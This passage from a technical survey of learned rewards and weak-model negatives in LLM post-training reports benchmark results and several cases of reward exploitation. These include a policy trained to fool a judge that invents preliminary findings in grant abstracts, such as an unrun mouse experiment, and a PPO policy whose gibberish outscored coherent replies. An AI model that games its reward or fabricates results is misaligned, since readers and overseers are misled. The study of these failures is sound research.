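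### Accuracy against SFT and verifiable rewards

These results compare the policies trained on learned rewards with SFT on the same demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on an automatic check.

| System | Policy | Task | SFT | Learned reward | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| R-AIRL | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
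| RARO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| RARO | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| RAL, 4B judge | Qwen3-0.6B | Multiplication | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| RAL, 32B judge | Qwen3-1.7B | Countdown | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| RAL, 32B judge | Qwen3-8B | Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The R-AIRL rows show results with its sparsest reward. With a reward for every token, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.4 per cent, well below SFT. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the drop to the discriminator's errors, more of which reach the policy when rewards are dense.

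RAL's small leads on multiplication and Countdown are within the margins of error, and it trained for longer than the runs with a verifiable reward. Its lead on chemical formulas is larger. Bou and colleagues suggest this is because a yes-or-no check gives no signal when all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, while the judge can still rank the closest answer highest. But SFT beat both methods by a wide margin on that task. Learning a reward helped most where the demonstrations left out working that the model needed, as in multiplication demonstrations that give only the product.

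### Picking answers at test time

With R-AIRL, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the same model beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings, which would be unlikely if the reward had learned only the expert's style. The largest gain, from 38.4 to 55.7 per cent, was for the policy that the dense reward had damaged. Reward models trained on one dataset also improved the choice of answers on the others.

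Majority voting needs no reward model and is a harder baseline to beat. Fanconi and colleagues sampled GSM8K answers from the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B. With two answers per question, voting added 0.3 points and selecting by reward added 5 to 6. With 16 answers, voting added 15.6 points, selecting by reward added 8 to 11, and weighting the votes by reward added 15 to 16. The reward carries information about correctness, but with many samples the votes already provide most of it.

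RARO's critic can run a knockout tournament between the policy's answers, with four verdicts per match. Neither answer in a match comes from the expert, so the critic cannot use the expert's answer as a key. With 16 answers per question, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, and from 54.4 to 75.0 per cent for the small model on Countdown. Cai and colleagues don't report results for majority voting, which might produce much of the same gain on DeepMath. It would help less on Countdown, where correct answers can take different forms.

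Jin and colleagues tested their reward model on solutions from four language models, with 64 solutions per question. On average, it beat a reward model trained on labelled reasoning steps by 2.4 points. Both reward models selected the answer whose solutions had the highest total score, so the choice also depended on how many solutions gave each answer.

### Tasks without an answer key

No check can confirm that a reward has learned what makes a poem good. Cai and colleagues trained RARO on about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 compare the model's poems with the originals. The 7-billion-parameter model won 25.0 per cent of comparisons, up from 5.9 per cent after SFT. Using the critic to choose among the model's poems in a tournament, which had helped greatly in mathematics, left the win rate at 25.0 per cent. Training with the critic therefore improved the model's poems, at least by GPT-5's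 standards, even though the critic could barely pick out the better ones.

Bou and colleagues trained two policies to write research abstracts without specifying that the references were all biomedical. One policy learned from a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 judge, which had information about the field and compared each abstract with a real one. By the end of training, 125 of this policy's 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The other policy learned from a 14-billion-parameter judge that kept training on the policy's current outputs. By the end, this policy wrote varied abstracts that were nearly all biomedical. This is consistent with the case against frozen rewards, but the judges also used different models and forms of reward.

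In the final experiment, a 32-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles alone. The judge had 235 billion parameters and was trained partly on replayed outputs. Its accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. Oscillation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a judge has forgotten old faults, which weakens the inference Cai and colleagues drew from their reward curve.

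Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to identify the generated one. Five language models were wrong 35 per cent of the time, up from at most 4 per cent before training. Biomedical researchers were wrong 55 per cent of the time, up from 44. The margins of error are about 9 points, so the human result may be due to chance.

Rewarding the policy for fooling the judge rewards it for resembling real proposals, which here encourages it to invent findings. Real proposals cite preliminary findings, so the policy learned to cite them too, although it had only a title to work from. One abstract reports that a new nanomedicine has already reduced kidney injury in mice, and the judge could not tell that the experiment never took place.

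## Weaker models as the source of negatives

RARO and RAL use the policy's own answers as negatives. A developer can instead take negatives from a third model that is weaker than both the demonstrator and the policy. These answers take less compute to generate, and in experiments with DPO they often improve the policy more than the policy's own mistakes do. There is much less evidence that they help when training a separate reward model, and in one experiment the policy ended up writing gibberish.

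### How wrongly ordered pairs shrink the reward

Labels are more reliable when the negatives come from a weak model. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) paired answers from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT, and always labelled the stronger model's answer as the positive. On a public leaderboard, GPT-4 won 95.3 per cent of comparisons with InstructGPT and 83.5 per cent of those with ChatGPT.

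Suppose a reward model can recognise only which of two answers is better, and the better answer is the negative in a share e of the pairs. If the model scores the better answer g above the worse one, the average pairwise loss is

−(1 − e) · log σ(g) − e · log σ(−g)

This is lowest when g = log( (1 − e) / e ). The table applies the formula to four pairings and counts a pair as wrongly ordered whenever the positive's source did not win the comparison. The third row comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5 per cent of pairs. The last row uses the summarisation experiment by Zeng and colleagues, in which the policy wrote its own negatives.

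| Positive over negative | Wrongly ordered | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 4.7% | 3.01 |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 16.5% | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B over Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5% | 1.42 |
| Pythia-6.9B over the trained 1B policy | 33% | 0.71 |

A smaller reward gap does little harm by itself, because GRPO standardises rewards and the better answer still scores higher. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs, the trained policy averaged 62.9 on eleven benchmarks, versus 63.4 with the original labels.

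The harm comes from features that wrong ordering does not affect, such as formatting. Suppose the positive's source uses bold headings in 90 per cent of its answers and the negative's source in 10 per cent. When only one answer in a pair has headings, it is the positive 98.8 per cent of the time, which gives headings a score gap of 4.39. If style and quality are otherwise unrelated, the gaps for headings and quality add up. With the Qwen pairs, a worse answer with headings would then score 2.97 above a better answer without them.

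Weak negatives, like base-model negatives, soon stop affecting training. If the weak model's programs usually crash, for example, a reward model may never learn about the edge cases that the policy's programs miss. *DynamicPO* (2026) reports a related problem in recommendation, where one method's score fell from 0.6922 with five negatives per positive to 0.6649 with 19. The paper attributes the drop to the many easy negatives outweighing the few near the decision boundary.

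### Two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues argue that the difference in quality within a pair can improve a policy even if neither answer is better than what the policy already writes. They call this the delta learning hypothesis. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B started with an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers as positives and two-heading answers as negatives raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

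The improvement and the excess both follow from the formula for an ideal policy, which multiplies the policy's starting probability for each answer by the density ratio of positives to negatives, raised to the power 1/β. In the three-answer example, suppose the policy starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a weak model with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) writes the positives, and a weaker one with (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) writes the negatives. At β = 1 the policy moves to about (0.63, 0.28, 0.09). It now gives the best answer, the first, more often, although the model that wrote the positives gives it only 20 per cent of the time. DPO takes the change between the weaker model and the weak one and applies it to a policy that is already better than both. The Tuned/Base reward similarly applies the change from base to fine-tuned model a second time.

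Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned model, to prefer answers from Qwen2.5-3B over those from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model averaged only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Let α_c, α_r and α_0 be the cosine similarities between the true parameters and those of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

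(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²) > α_0 · overlap

The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the direction of the student's errors. With similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the left side is 0.102, so the overlap must be below 0.146. Most pairs of teachers would meet this condition if their errors were random, because random errors in many dimensions barely overlap. But language models' errors are not random. If the student is already long-winded and the better teacher is more long-winded than the worse one, training will reinforce the fault.

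### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the answers from one to five. The trained policy improved as the average rating gap between positives and negatives grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model left the policy worse than it started. In those two runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that this was harmful because both answers were much better than the policy's own.

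These results support using weaker negatives but don't show that the gap itself matters most. For each source of positives, the weakest negative generator also produced the widest gap, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the gap from the effect of using a weak generator.

*Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) used a very wide gap for its reasoning model, with Qwen3-32B writing the positives and Qwen3-0.6B the negatives. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 70.3 before this training, 64.5 after further SFT on the positives and 72.9 after DPO on the pairs, although DPO lowered its instruction-following score from 79.7 to 75.2. The policy trained with DPO was still ahead after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, averaging 74.1 compared with 71.9 without DPO. The negatives therefore made otherwise harmful demonstrations useful, but the comparison doesn't include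 a stronger negative generator.

Xu and colleagues compared negative generators with the positives held fixed. They trained LLaMA-7B with DPO, using GPT-4's answers as positives, and measured its win rate against a version fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. The DPO-trained model won 59.6 per cent of comparisons when InstructGPT wrote the negatives and 56.0 per cent when ChatGPT did. Even InstructGPT was probably stronger than LLaMA-7B, so this shows the benefit of a generator weaker than the demonstrator, but not necessarily of one weaker than the policy.

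### From easy pairs to hard ones

A developer could try to get both benefits by starting with weak negatives and moving to stronger ones. Xu and colleagues tested this, starting from the model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers and using GPT-4's answers as positives throughout.

| Source of the negatives | AlpacaEval, against SFT on ChatGPT | AlpacaEval, against SFT on GPT-4 | WizardLM, against SFT on ChatGPT |
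|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT throughout | 70.4% | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InstructGPT, then ChatGPT | 67.3% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| ChatGPT, then InstructGPT | 70.1% | 56.0% | 72.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that starting with easy pairs helps, but the evidence for ordering the negatives is weak. On AlpacaEval, both mixed schedules did slightly worse than using InstructGPT's answers as negatives throughout. The easy-to-hard schedule did best on WizardLM, which has only 218 prompts. They gained more consistently by keeping InstructGPT's answers as the negatives and switching the positives from GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's during training. That schedule won 72.5 per cent in the first AlpacaEval comparison, against 68.8 per cent for the reverse order.

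### A weaker model's mistakes or the policy's own

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students on GPT-4o's programs, then ran DPO on 24,248 other problems. Every positive passed its unit tests and every negative failed at least one, so differences in label reliability cannot explain the results. Within each student size, only the source of the negatives changed. The table gives the share of sampled programs that were correct, with four random samples for each of 5,000 held-out problems. "More SFT" uses the same positives without negatives.

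| Student | More SFT | Negatives from 0.5B | From 3B | From student before SFT | From student after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 54.6% | 52.7% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 65.9% | 65.1% |

In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller Qwen model, the smaller model's negatives worked better than both versions of the student's own. Generating the smaller models' answers took an estimated 0.9 to 50.1 per cent of the compute needed to generate the original student's. Replacing only some of the student's negatives also helped. For the 14B student, accuracy rose from 59.7 to 61.6 per cent when Llama-1B supplied a quarter of the negatives, and to 63.3 per cent when it supplied all of them.

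Training on its own negatives seems to have made the fine-tuned 14B student less consistent but not much less capable. It solved 73.7 per cent of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 74.0 per cent when the negatives came from the 3B model, but its average accuracy was more than four points lower. One possible reason is that a near miss contains many correct steps. Cai, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a task that requires `max(xs)`. A weak model might write `min(xs)`, while a stronger one might write `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. Lowering the probability of the second program can also lower the probability of the correct `max(xs)` within it.

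The advantage was less consistent in mathematics. On MATH-500, the 72B student scored 91.8 per cent with its own negatives, slightly higher than with negatives from three of the four smaller Qwen models.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the negatives had to be attempts at the same problem. For the 14B student, the 3B model's programs for the right problem gave 62.6 per cent, and its programs for other problems gave 62.0. Shuffling the code tokens in the programs for other problems still gave 61.7, while gibberish gave 60.9, the same as more SFT. Much of the gain therefore came from making a certain kind of code less likely in general. This may not carry over to a separate reward model, which could reject programs for other problems just by checking whether they address the prompt. That check would not help to rank the policy's answers, which nearly always address the prompt.

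In another test, Cai, Zhu and colleagues had each source write eight candidates per problem, then compared negatives that the fine-tuned student was more likely to write with ones it was less likely to write. They matched the candidates for length and for the share of tests passed. With the 1.5B model as the source, the less likely negatives gave 63.1 per cent, compared with 61.9 for the more likely ones. This benefit presumably has a limit. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that pushing down an answer that is already extremely unlikely teaches the policy little and can shift probability to the wrong outputs. The gibberish result fits that argument, since DPO suppressed gibberish most strongly but gained almost nothing from it at this scale.

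### The style of a fixed pair of models

When one model writes every positive and another writes every negative, the source can again stand in for quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one feature predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share p_c of positives and p_r of negatives, guessing from it alone, with ties broken at random, is right with probability

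½ + ½ · | p_c − p_r |

If one model uses headings in 90 per cent of its answers and the other in 10 per cent, a reward model can tell their answers apart with 90 per cent accuracy from headings alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that used only eleven formatting features separated the answers of one pair of models perfectly.

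Curci and colleagues trained four models with DPO on data from five such pairs. The average gain across seven benchmarks was 0.1 to 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 to 3.8 points for judge-labeled data from many models. They don't explain why Geng and colleagues got such different results. The two groups used different policies and mostly different generators, and Curci and colleagues found that their pairs needed unusually low learning rates.

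Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the gains for three of the four policies, to between 0.5 and 2.0 points. In that dataset, three mid-ranked models wrote positives in some pairs and negatives in others, so their styles no longer identified the label. A developer with demonstrations from a single expert can't mix the roles this way. Adding more negative generators would make the negatives harder to recognise by one model's habits, but the expert's habits would still mark every positive.

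### When the reward model is separate

All these gains come from training the policy directly on pairs. Xu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on answers from GPT-4 and InstructGPT and used it for PPO. They tried three strengths of KL penalty, and the best resulting policy won none of its comparisons. In one example, the reward model scored a garbled reply about a recipe at 34.6 and a coherent one at 22.2.

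Xu and colleagues blame overfitting to differences in wording between the two sources. Another explanation, based on the theory, is that neither GPT-4 nor InstructGPT writes such gibberish, so the training data did not determine its score. The PPO setup may also have been poor. With two public reward models, the answers stayed coherent, but the policy won only 36.1 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuned model it had started from. Using the policy's current answers as negatives alongside the weak model's would at least have included the gibberish once the policy began to write it.
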